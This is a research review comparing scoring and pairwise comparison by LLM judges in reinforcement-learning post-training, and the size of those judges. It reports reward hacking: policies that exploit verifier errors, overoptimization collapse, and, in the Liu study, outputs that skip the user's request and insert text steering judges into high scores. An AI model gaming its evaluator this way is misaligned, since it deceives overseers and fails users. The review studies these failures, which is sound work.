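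The policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge 72 billion. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each question before training began. The researchers tested the policies on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks, after one epoch (600 steps) and two epochs (1,100 steps). The untrained policy scored 32.13.

| Reward | Reported calls per question | Hours | Score, first epoch | Score, second epoch |
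|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five variants | 8 | 11.48 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

After the first epoch, the model trained with three knockout tournaments scored 6 points higher than the one trained with all-pairs comparison, with 25% fewer calls and 23.5% less time. The researchers conclude that tournaments offer a better trade-off between quality and efficiency.

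### Why the hours don't follow the calls

A single knockout tournament takes fewer judge calls than pointwise scoring, but the training run that used knockouts took five times as long. Reading two reports per call instead of one can't explain a gap that large.

The pointwise figure of eight calls is also too low, because three of the five pointwise variants score each criterion in a separate call, which takes 40 to 56 calls per question. The average over all five is therefore about 27 to 37 calls, roughly as many as all-pairs comparison needs. Many of those calls repeat the same question and report, so caching could make them quick.

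Each additional knockout added only 3 to 5 hours. If the first one took about as long, the rest of the run took about 55 hours, nearly five times as long as a whole pointwise run. Waiting between rounds isn't a convincing explanation either, because all-pairs comparison has no rounds and still took 15 hours longer than four knockouts, which used the same number of calls.

The researchers give no reason. The policies may have behaved differently. A response could run to 18,000 tokens and include several searches, so a policy that learned to search more and write longer reports would slow down every later step. The load on the judge's server or the search tool may also have varied between runs. In either case, the hours don't measure how much time comparing takes, and the 23.5% saving may have little to do with the tournament.

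### How much of the ranking is luck

The scores vary in ways that are hard to explain by the method. A fourth knockout adds information about the reports, but the run with four scored 6 points lower than the run with three after the first epoch and 7 points higher after the second. Each result comes from a single training run of between 1,696 and 3,648 GPU-hours.

The researchers tried ten tournament settings, running each of the two versions with one, two, three, four and eight repeats. Their scores averaged 47.1 after the first epoch (standard deviation 3.9) and 51.8 after the second (standard deviation 3.1), each only about 1 point above all-pairs comparison. If all ten settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would typically score about 53 after the first epoch and 57 after the second. The actual best scores were 52.3 and 55.1, so chance alone could explain them.

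The gap between comparing and scoring is also less certain than it looks from the averages. One pointwise variant, GDPO, scores each criterion separately and puts the scores on a common scale before adding them. Its result rose from 40.61 after the first epoch to 50.71 after the second, about the same as all-pairs comparison (50.57). The other four variants ended between 32 and 41.

The main test used the same 72-billion-parameter judge as training. When a different judge graded the first-epoch policies, all-pairs comparison led GDPO by only 2.0 points, down from 5.6. The pointwise variant that had done best with the training judge, at 42.8, fell to 24.2, the lowest score of any trained policy. It had probably learned to exploit errors specific to the training judge. All four knockout runs still beat all-pairs comparison, by 3 to 8 points, but their order changed, and the run with four repeats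 now ranked first among them.

Tournaments consistently beat ordinary pointwise GRPO. One further experiment used a 3-billion-parameter policy, and another used a different judge model during training. In both, all four tournament settings scored higher than the two pointwise runs. Neither experiment included GDPO or all-pairs comparison.

### The same formats on chat answers

Several of the same researchers later tested these rewards on ordinary chat and writing prompts, and all-pairs comparison did better than the tournament. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for 480 steps, with eight answers per prompt and the same judge for every reward.

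Their own method has the judge compare every pair on each of three to five criteria. The win rates form a table with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion. Criteria that separate the answers well, and don't duplicate other criteria, get more weight. An answer's reward is then

D_worst / (D_best + D_worst)

where D_best is its distance from a profile made up of the group's best result on each criterion, and D_worst is its distance from the corresponding worst profile.

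The table includes the best pointwise method, DAPO, and the best of the earlier pairwise methods, RRC-SCR, which compares all pairs.

| Reward | Calls per group | Judge tokens | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (DAPO) | 8 | 0.07 billion | 68.2 | 33.5 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| Tournament | not reported | not reported | 76.6 | 33.7 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
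| All pairs (RRC-SCR) | 28 | 0.58 billion | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| Matrix, one call per pair | 28 | 0.52 billion | 83.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Matrix, one call per pair and criterion | 112 | 2.00 billion | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

Shen and colleagues also filled in the matrix from pointwise scores, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. That version averaged 57.9, 5.2 points below the version with comparisons. This difference is one of the cleanest measurements of the format's effect, because both versions calculate the reward the same way.

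The calculation also affects the score. Replacing the distance formula with a weighted average of the same win rates lowered the score from 63.0 to 59.8, which is below the score for ordinary all-pairs comparison, a method that uses a quarter as many calls.

### Comparison tests and scoring tests

Nearly all of the lead in that table comes from two of the four tests. All-pairs comparison beat pointwise scoring by 15.4 points on AlpacaEval and 6.5 on Arena-Hard, but by only 1.4 on WritingBench, and it trailed by 0.5 on WildBench. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older 7-billion-parameter policy, comparison led by 30.3 points on AlpacaEval and 2.9 on Arena-Hard. The two formats tied on WritingBench, and comparison trailed by 0.7 points on WildBench.

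AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare the policy's answer with another model's. WildBench and WritingBench usually grade each answer on its own. The policies trained on comparisons therefore did much better in comparisons and about equally well when a judge scored their answers.

Motwani and colleagues found a similar pattern in fiction writing. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on feedback from a frozen copy of itself, which either scored stories or compared all pairs of them. They tried each format both with all the criteria from the start and with a curriculum that added one criterion every 100 steps. GPT-5.2 judged the results.

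| Training | Win rate, FictionBench | Win rate, Creative Writing v3 | Score, Creative Writing v3 | Score, LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria, scoring | 57.5% | 61.1% | 48.5 | 80.3 |
| All criteria, comparing | 69.6% | 68.2% | 47.6 | 82.0 |
| Curriculum, scoring | 55.7% | 61.4% | 49.8 | 79.6 |
| Curriculum, comparing | 73.9% | 69.3% | 50.1 | 80.9 |

Comparing raised the win rates by 7 to 18 points but changed the scores by less than 2. The gap on FictionBench is the most reliable. On Creative Writing v3, the full method's win rate ranged from 51% to 72% across three random orders of the criteria, so a difference of 7 or 8 points could easily be due to chance.

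On health questions, the format made almost no difference. With the curriculum, scoring improved the policy's HealthBench result by 13.4% and comparing improved it by 14.6%. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had checked, the gains were 23.9% and 25.4%. If each criterion takes a separate call, comparing requires 364 calls per prompt once all 13 criteria are in use, and scoring requires 104.

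Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the criteria. A judge can reliably check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, so comparing adds little, whereas the quality of a plot is easier to judge against another story. But HealthBench also grades each answer against a list of criteria, so this result also fits the pattern in the writing tests. A test in *Tournament-GRPO* on HealthBench-Professional fits it as well, with scores of 48.2 to 50.6 for the pointwise policies, 51.7 for all-pairs comparison and 51.1 to 52.5 for the knockouts.

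One explanation for the pattern is that ties in the scoring tests hide real improvements. Another is that training on comparisons teaches the policy to produce features, such as a confident tone or greater length, that win comparisons without making the answer much better.

Token counts from Shen and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. Comparing two answers on one criterion took 2,321 tokens per call, more than twice the 1,070 for scoring one answer, even though the comparison prompt includes the question and instructions only once. The policies trained on comparisons therefore probably wrote longer answers. But in the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, most of the advantage of all-pairs comparison remained after the correction for length.

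Human judgments could help settle this, but they don't yet cover both formats. Three professional annotators preferred stories from a model trained with Motwani and colleagues' full method to stories from the untrained model 70.5% of the time, though they didn't read stories from a model trained on scores.

The lead of *ArenaRL* on writing tests is a partial exception to the pattern, but its pairwise judge read more than the pointwise one.

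### Win rates without comparisons

Some of the benefit of comparing may come from turning judgments into win rates, which doesn't require a pairwise judge. Wang and colleagues, working on image generators, scored each image separately, then rewarded it by the share of images in its group that scored lower. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, with the same scoring model and no extra judging.

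Using win rates instead of raw scores changes only the gaps between rewards. An image with an unusually high score no longer gets an unusually large advantage, so training reinforces whatever the scoring model overrates less strongly. The result supports using win rates for stability, but doesn't show that they produce better images overall.

Processing both images together can still make the judge more accurate. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating driving scenes, compares two small judges built on the same frozen image model. The judge that processed both images together picked the better one in 95% of test pairs, compared with 91% for the judge that scored them separately.

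### Equal steps or equal compute

These studies all compare policies after similar amounts of training rather than at equal total compute, which favours the formats that use more compute on each step. The choice of what to hold equal can reverse a result, as it did in the math experiments with finer feedback.

The *Tournament-GRPO* figures allow a rough comparison by time. GDPO had reached 50.71 after 1,100 steps, which take about 21 hours at the average pointwise speed. All-pairs comparison was at 46.25 after 89 hours, and the best knockout run was at 52.28 after 68. GDPO makes more calls than some of the other pointwise variants, so it may have needed more than 21 hours, but even four times that would be less than the all-pairs time.

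However, spending the saved hours on more steps helps only if the policy keeps improving. Of the other four pointwise variants, two got worse between the two tests and two gained less than 1.5 points. In the fiction experiments, the policy trained on scores stopped improving early, at a win rate of 55% to 65%, while the one trained on comparisons with the curriculum was still improving after 1,000 steps.

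The compute used in the experiment by Shen and colleagues can be estimated by assuming answers of about 1,000 tokens and counting two operations per parameter for each token that a model reads or writes and six for each token it trains on. The judge uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. The entire run therefore takes about 1.6 times as much compute with all-pairs comparison as with pointwise scoring, so the same compute would cover about 760 pointwise steps instead of 480. The difference depends heavily on the judge. If it used all 35 billion parameters for every token, all-pairs comparison would take more than four times as much compute.

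Extra pointwise calls don't seem to close the gap on their own. The score-based version of the matrix method averaged 57.9, compared with 62.2 for the version that used comparisons. The score-based version needed about 32 calls per group if it scored each criterion separately, close to the 28 comparisons the other version made, though the comparisons used roughly twice as many tokens.

The judge calls saved by scoring outputs one at a time could also be used for larger groups. Bai and colleagues give this as a reason for scoring images individually, and Song and colleagues developed their pointwise judge partly to avoid the extra computation of comparisons during training. Bai and colleagues trained most of their image generators with groups of 24, and comparing every pair in a group that size would take 276 calls. They didn't test whether larger groups helped more than better judgments would.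 In *ArenaRL*, doubling the group size to 16 raised the travel score more than any change of tournament design did.

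## Does a cheaper judge do more harm than a cheaper format?

In the training runs covered so far, using scores instead of comparisons mostly reduced the gains. Poor judges did more harm, leaving several policies much worse than before training.

### Eight judges, one format

Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with eight judges. They used 3,000 math problems whose answers a program can't reliably check. The judges saw no reference answer and scored one solution at a time.

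| Judge | Type | Parameters | Competition math | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 35.20 | 15.57 |
| Athene | Scalar | 8 billion | 29.75 | 13.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Scalar | 8 billion | 35.96 | 16.93 |
| AceMath | Scalar | 7 billion | 36.12 | 16.24 |
| Llama-3.1 | Generative | 8 billion | 35.67 | 15.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (the policy's starting model) | Generative | 1.7 billion | 38.84 | 17.84 |
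| Qwen3-32B | Generative | 32 billion | 41.88 | 16.48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Generative | 120 billion | 41.29 | 16.36 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | Generative | 32 billion | 43.41 | 18.75 |

The math column averages five competitions with about 30 problems each, so a gap of a point or two may be chance. The larger differences are hard to attribute to chance. The policy improved by 0.9 points with feedback from the best scalar model, 3.6 with feedback from its own starting model and 8.2 with feedback from the trained 32-billion-parameter judge.

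A small judge that reasons may even need less compute than a larger scalar one. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge can read a 1,000-token solution and write 3,700 tokens about it in as many operations as an 8-billion-parameter model uses to read the solution. The small judge takes longer, though, because it has to write out its reasoning.

Llama-3.1 wrote out its assessments but did no better than the two stronger scalar models, so writing out an assessment isn't enough by itself. Judges' test scores also didn't reliably predict how much a policy would improve. Skywork led a public ranking of reward models, but the policy trained with it barely improved.

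To train the 32-billion-parameter judge, Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem from the policy, had GPT-OSS-120B mark each one right or wrong, and rewarded the judge for giving the same mark. This raised the judge's accuracy by about 10 points and the policy's math score from 41.88 to 43.41. The same training didn't help the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose policy scored 37.79 with it and 38.84 without it. Two other 32-billion-parameter judges, trained on solutions from other models, got better at marking those models' solutions, but their policies scored 41.08 and 40.41, slightly below the 41.88 with the untrained judge.

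Reference answers can make up for a smaller judge. When the judge had the correct answer, the policy scored 40.70 with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 41.16 with the untrained 32-billion-parameter one. Without reference answers, the gap was 3 points.

### A small verifier that made the policy worse

In another experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, the wrong judge did far more damage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other mathematical expressions. A verifier decided whether the policy's final answer was equivalent to a reference answer. They tried a rule-based program called math-verify, a 1.5-billion-parameter model called general-verifier, and GPT-OSS-120B. They then repeated the training on competition problems, most of which have numerical answers. The last two columns show the policy's average over tests with several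 kinds of answer.

| Verifier | Agreement with people on hard cases | After training on complex expressions | After training on mostly numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| math-verify | 5.95% | 16.30 | 28.67 |
| general-verifier | 82.74% | 9.54 | 29.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 31.80 | 30.45 |

With complex expressions, the small verifier lowered the average by 3.8 points and the large one raised it by 18.5. With mostly numerical answers, all three worked about equally well.

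The agreement figures come from 168 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent. Exactly one of them was right in each case, so math-verify's 5.95% and o3's 94.05% must add up to 100%. Math-verify does much better on ordinary answers, which helps explain how it could train a better policy than a model that scored much higher on this test.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly harm training. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 12.5 to 0.42. Random verifier mistakes alone shouldn't make a policy fail at problems it could already solve, so the policy probably found a kind of answer that general-verifier accepts whether or not it is correct.

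The same verifier helped in the earlier experiment, where it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's math score from 35.20 to 37.67. A cheaper verifier can therefore be good enough for one set of problems and very harmful for another.

The compute a judge needs is also a poor guide to its quality here. The small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B agreed with people on 92.26% of the hard cases, more than a specialised verifier eight times its size. GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about 3.4 times as much compute per token as general-verifier, although it takes up far more memory.

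### How overoptimization grows with training

The standard description of this kind of failure comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human raters, optimised policies against weaker reward models, and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. The gold score first rose and then fell, following the formula

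R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and on how much data it learned from.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance. At *e* (about 2.7) times the peak distance, the whole gain is gone. Suppose α is 1 for two judges, and β is 0.5 for the weaker one and 0.25 for the stronger one:

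| Distance *d* | Gain with the weaker judge | Gain with the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 1.4 (peak) | 2.0 |
| 7.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| 20.1 | −10.0 | 5.0 (peak) |

With these values, the two judges give indistinguishable results in a short run, but a long run with the weaker judge leaves the model worse than no training would. A developer who tests a cheap judge for 100 steps could therefore miss the harm it does over 1,000.

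*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

The 2022 law left the effect of the amount of preference data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

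√( min(log M, K) )

where *M* is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Moving further from the starting model stops paying off once *K* reaches about log *M*, and the policy then risks overoptimization. More data helps only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, raises √log *M* by just 40%. The formula fitted their experiments closely with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. However, they picked or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy, which may find weaknesses that such a pool of answers doesn't contain.

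Fixing a cheap judge's known biases may not be enough. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that reducing a reward model's reliance on one feature, such as length, can shift optimization pressure onto related features.

Two studies from November 2026 measured the damage from imperfect rewards in settings where the true outcome was known. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies trained on an exact reward finished with an average true reward of 0.871, while two runs with a degraded verifier finished at 0.667 and 0.639. The paper relates the damage to the verifier's error rate multiplied by the share of training steps in which rewards within a group differed. A verifier that gives every answer the same reward wastes the training run but does little harm. In a replication, a verifier whose reward had saturated at 0.999 lowered the true reward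 by only 0.019.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained an agent to run a simulated store. The first reward graded single decisions about restocking onions. It rose reliably in training, but the store's value over 90 days fell. The reward left out how an order affected delivery minimums, later spoilage and the cash left for other products. Grading the whole period fixed this. A better judge or a comparison would not have helped if it had been applied only to the single decision.

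### Judges that reason and judges that don't

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the gold-judge design to general requests. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used its scores to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained for up to 1,200 steps, with a judge scoring each rollout separately.

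Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge. When that judge didn't use reasoning, the policy's scores from the gold judge rose at first and then collapsed, whatever the size of the training judge. Larger training judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, as the 2022 law would suggest. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent the collapse. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising.

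Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test didn't predict which policies would collapse. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.82 | Collapsed |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria for each request | 89.72 | Collapsed |
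| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.99 | Collapsed |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.94 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.34 | High |

Longer reasoning helped too. The best 8-billion-parameter judge wrote 982 tokens of reasoning on average. A version that wrote 200 tokens led to weaker policies, and one that wrote 43 led to a more severe collapse. A developer who shortens the judge's reasoning to save time could lose much of its benefit.

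But the high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them used the same trick. They failed to do what the user had asked and included text that led the judge to rate this as the right response. The gold judge still gave such outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades Arena-Hard by comparing answers. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, above several much stronger models.

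These results don't show that reasoning judges are harder to game, because the policy learned to exploit both kinds of judge. The successful reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots, so a trick that worked on them also worked on the gold judge. The gold judge could detect only the exploitation of judges without reasoning. The math results of Aggarwal and colleagues are safer evidence for reasoning, because they were scored against known answers.

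A better judge also doesn't always produce a measurably better policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared two judges, one of which was better calibrated and ranked the policy's answers more accurately. Training with the better judge improved the policy by 3.3 points on 60 competition problems, while training with the other improved it by 1.2. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the researchers call the comparison unresolved.

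### A strong judge that scores or a weak one that compares

Liu and colleagues come closest to varying both the judge and the format. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to compare answers, one with reasoning and one without, and trained a Llama policy with each, using its win rates as the reward. The judges agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% and 90.0% of pairs, respectively. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge collapsed under the gold judge, and the other earned high scores with manipulative answers. Both failures also occurred with scoring, so switching to comparisons did not prevent them.

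Training with comparisons also took about six times as long as training with scores on the same hardware. A judge that writes 982 tokens of reasoning about a 1,000-token answer processes about twice as many tokens as one that writes nothing, although writing is slower than reading. In this experiment, reasoning made more difference than comparing and probably took less additional compute.

The chat results from Aggarwal and colleagues are less clear. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same chat prompts with two of the 8-billion-parameter scalar models, which can be compared with the small reasoning judge from their test of formats. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, the policy trained with Skywork scored 43.0, close to the 43.9 from training with the small judge's all-pairs comparisons and above the 40.1 from training with its scores. If answers and reasoning each run to 1,000 tokens, Skywork needs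 between a fifth and a half as much compute as the comparisons, depending on whether the small judge sees each pair in both orders.

On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, however, the comparisons scored 8.5, against 6.0 for Skywork and 6.4 before training. In creative writing they scored 14.7 and Skywork 8.4, but Athene, by far the worst judge of math, scored 15.8. How strong a judge is evidently depends on the task. Language models grade these benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues showed that a policy can fool such graders.

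Comparing answers doesn't make the choice of judge less important, at least in evaluation. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) compared its system for answering questions from retrieved documents with a baseline, showing the judges each pair of answers in both orders. On the same 20 topics, the system won 17.5%, 25.0% or 45.0% of the time, depending on which of three GPT-5.6 models judged. With so few topics, the exact figures are uncertain, and the judges weren't equally independent of the systems.

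A fair test would give both options the same amount of compute. For eight answers of 1,000 tokens, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, a pointwise judge processes 16,000 tokens. Comparing every pair takes 168,000 tokens in both orders, or 84,000 in one order. For the same compute, a pointwise judge can therefore use 10.5 or 5.25 times as many parameters per token, so scoring with a 32-billion-parameter judge takes about as much compute as comparing pairs with a judge of 3 billion parameters in both orders, or 6 billion in one order.

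On math, the larger judge looks worthwhile. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter judge with the untrained 32-billion-parameter one added 3 points, and training the larger judge added another 1.5. But nobody has shown what the small judge would have achieved on math by comparing solutions. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't vary the size of the reasoning judge on chat and writing, where comparing seems to help most.

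Judges mattered more than formats in this evidence partly because the judges differed so widely, from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with exploitable errors to a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model. The choice between two competent judges may matter less than the choice between scoring and comparing.

The missing experiment would train one policy with an 18-billion-parameter reasoning judge that scores answers and another with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that compares all pairs in both orders. The two judges would use about the same compute. Both policies would train on the same chat prompts for long enough for overoptimization to appear. People would have to grade the results, since answers that exploit the judges' errors might also get high grades from another model.

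## What have laboratories chosen, and do they give cost as the reason?

Laboratories have had to choose judges and formats without the results of such an experiment. Their technical reports describe some of these choices, and a few give reasons. Cost is one of the reasons, but it has mostly limited the number of comparisons. Judges have also come to use more compute. In 2022 OpenAI used a judge far smaller than its largest policy, while some recent judges use several times as much compute per token as the policy they train.

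### The choice OpenAI made in 2022

OpenAI had people rank answers for InstructGPT in order to collect comparisons faster, since a single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

Rankings also saved compute when OpenAI trained the reward model. If the 36 pairs had been separate training examples, the model would have had to process each answer eight times. The developers instead put all the pairs for a prompt into one example, so the model processed each answer once. This also stopped the overfitting they had seen when they shuffled the pairs together.

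The reward model, which scored answers one by one during reinforcement learning, had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion. The researchers said that a small reward model saved a lot of compute and that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

OpenAI gave cost as a reason for using a small judge, but cost was probably not the main reason for scoring answers one at a time. Its training algorithm, PPO, trains an extra model to predict the reward and checks whether an answer did better than predicted. PPO therefore needs only one answer per prompt, which leaves no group to compare. GRPO replaced that prediction with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, so every training step produces answers that a judge could compare.

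### A ring for one model, all pairs for another

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on a model with about 32 billion parameters, gives cost as the reason most clearly. During training on human preferences, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing all pairs would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, an approach NVIDIA calls "prohibitively expensive" for large groups. The researchers instead arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one with the next, which takes 16 comparisons.

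The judge was a 235-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family that NVIDIA had trained further. It reads the conversation and two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score *p* from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained the judge with this reward:

−10 · *I* − |h₁ − h₁*| − |h₂ − h₂*| − |p − p*|

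where h₁ and h₂ are the judge's helpfulness scores, the starred values are the correct labels, and *I* is 1 if the judge breaks the required format and 0 otherwise.

During policy training, an answer's reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from two comparisons. If both answers in a comparison get the same helpfulness score, the software adds 3.5 − *p* to the first answer's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's, where *p* is the ranking score. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking score is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5.

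Scores from 1 to 5 avoid the ring's many ties because they can order answers that were never compared directly. This works only if the judge applies the same standard to every pair, and pointwise scoring also requires a consistent standard. An answer compared with two weak neighbours may still get a score that is too high. The ring does balance position without extra comparisons, because each answer comes first in one comparison and second in the other.

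The ring takes as many judge calls as scoring each answer alone, though the judge reads every answer twice. The saving over comparing all pairs matters because the judge uses 22 billion parameters per token and the policy only 3.2 billion. If the policy writes 4,000 tokens per rollout, including its reasoning, and each judge call processes 3,000, then by the usual count of operations judging takes 56% of the compute with the ring and 91% with all pairs. Switching from the ring to all pairs makes the whole stage take 4.7 times as much compute.

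NVIDIA chose a generative judge because earlier studies had found that such judges generalise better and reduce reward hacking. A scalar model would have needed far less compute, but the researchers saved compute by leaving out most of the comparisons instead.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), also at NVIDIA, instead compared all pairs of answers in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* because they wanted a high-quality training signal. They started from the same pretrained model and used the same judge design, numbers of prompts and answers, and method of averaging scores.

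They don't explain how they had enough compute for it, but the stage took only about 30 steps, and a compute-heavy format is more feasible in a short stage. Those steps required about 461,000 comparisons in total, against 61,000 with a ring. Under the assumptions above, the same compute would cover about 140 steps with a ring.

We can't tell from the results which choice was better. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 83.5 on Arena-Hard and Nemotron 3 Nano scored 67.7, but the two models had different training data and stages. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, distillation alone raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5. The model learned from specialised versions of itself, one of which had trained with a preference judge, so comparisons may have helped indirectly. The finished model scored 88.2.

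The developers did drop a judge from another training stage to save compute. That stage taught the model to follow instructions that a program can check, such as keeping an answer under 200 words. An earlier version of the recipe had added a reward model there to protect general answer quality, but they removed it because later stages would repair any loss of quality.

Checking answers with programs also takes time and computing power. In their coding stage, testing 2,048 programs took 427 seconds per step on 384 processor cores.

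### Larger judges for stronger policies

NVIDIA used the comparing judge more in its next models. For Nano, it had used the judge only in a separate preference stage. For Super, it used one throughout the main stage, which covered 21 kinds of task, and again in a final preference stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a judge built on the same 235-billion-parameter model but trained to follow written principles, so that developers could steer the policy on subjects such as safety.

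Super's training was also asynchronous, unlike Nano's, so judging could overlap with writing new answers. The report gives a group size of 16 for the main stage, but doesn't specify which pairs the judge compared.

For the largest model in the family, NVIDIA replaced the judge with a bigger one. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), as policies became more capable, they were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the judge, particularly when it was smaller or weaker than the policy. Using judges that reason helped, but many failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built a new judge on Ultra itself, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, 2.5 times as many as the old judge used.

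The new judge still compares two answers. If it receives several principles, it scores and ranks the answers under each one before giving an overall judgment, and only the overall scores are used as reward. These extra steps probably make its verdicts longer and require more compute. But developers can correct a weakness in the policy by changing the principles, without retraining the judge.

The report doesn't compare the old and new judges in training, so it is unclear how much the larger judge reduced exploitation. It does show that NVIDIA considered a weak judge a serious enough problem to justify the extra compute for a stronger one.

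NVIDIA also limited where it needed the comparing judge. It trained more than ten specialised teacher models and then transferred their skills to a single model. The judge helped train the chat teacher, while other teachers learned from tests and other checks. During the transfer, the single model learned from the teachers' token probabilities rather than from a judge's verdicts.

A laboratory can also reuse a judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a compact model for personal computers that uses about 9 billion parameters per token. NVIDIA trained it on preferences with the Ultra judge, which uses about six times as many parameters per token. Reuse spreads the cost of developing a judge over several models, but each call still takes as much computation as before. The report also mentions a penalty on long reasoning to save tokens, but the wording doesn't make clear whether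 it applied to the judge or the new model.

### Other developers

The Korean company Motif Technologies used different formats for different tasks. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a teacher model for office work, trained to produce spreadsheets, slides and written reports. A judge compares each document with a fixed reference document, seeing the pair in both orders. The teacher's document scores 1 if the judge prefers it more often than the reference, 0 if less often, and 0.5 if equally often.

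For a group of eight, this takes 16 calls instead of 56. The developers explain only that programs can't reliably assess the quality of documents, and don't mention cost. Judging was probably a small part of the cost anyway, since the policy could run for up to 45 minutes and 100 turns on each task.

The average reward also shows whether the policy is improving, which win rates within a group do not. But there are only three possible rewards, so if every document in a group loses to the reference, they all get the same reward and the policy can't learn which was best.

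For Korean chat, a judge read one answer at a time and checked it against eight faults, such as repetition, going off topic or mixing in English unnecessarily. An answer with any fault earned 0. The reward for the others depended only on length:

| Length of an acceptable answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Under 256 tokens | 0.5 |
| 256 to 511 tokens | 1.0 |
| 512 to 1,023 tokens | 1.5 |
| 1,024 tokens or more | 1.0 |

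If all the answers in a group pass, length alone decides which ones training encourages. The method therefore can't teach the policy to prefer the better of two acceptable answers, whereas a comparison could. Even so, the developers report better instruction following in both Korean and English.

Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, judged its own answers where no program could check them. Its developers at Kimi call this "scalable, rubric-based feedback". According to Nain's *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, the model acted as critic and ranked answers by comparing them in pairs against several sets of criteria. Such a judge can improve along with the policy, but it may also share the policy's blind spots.

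DeepSeek trained specialised versions of its V4 model with GRPO and then merged them by distillation. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that for tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced V4's scalar reward models with a generative one. Kili says this reduces the need for human labelling. The new judge may well need more compute per answer than the old ones, so a developer could spend more on judging and still save money overall.

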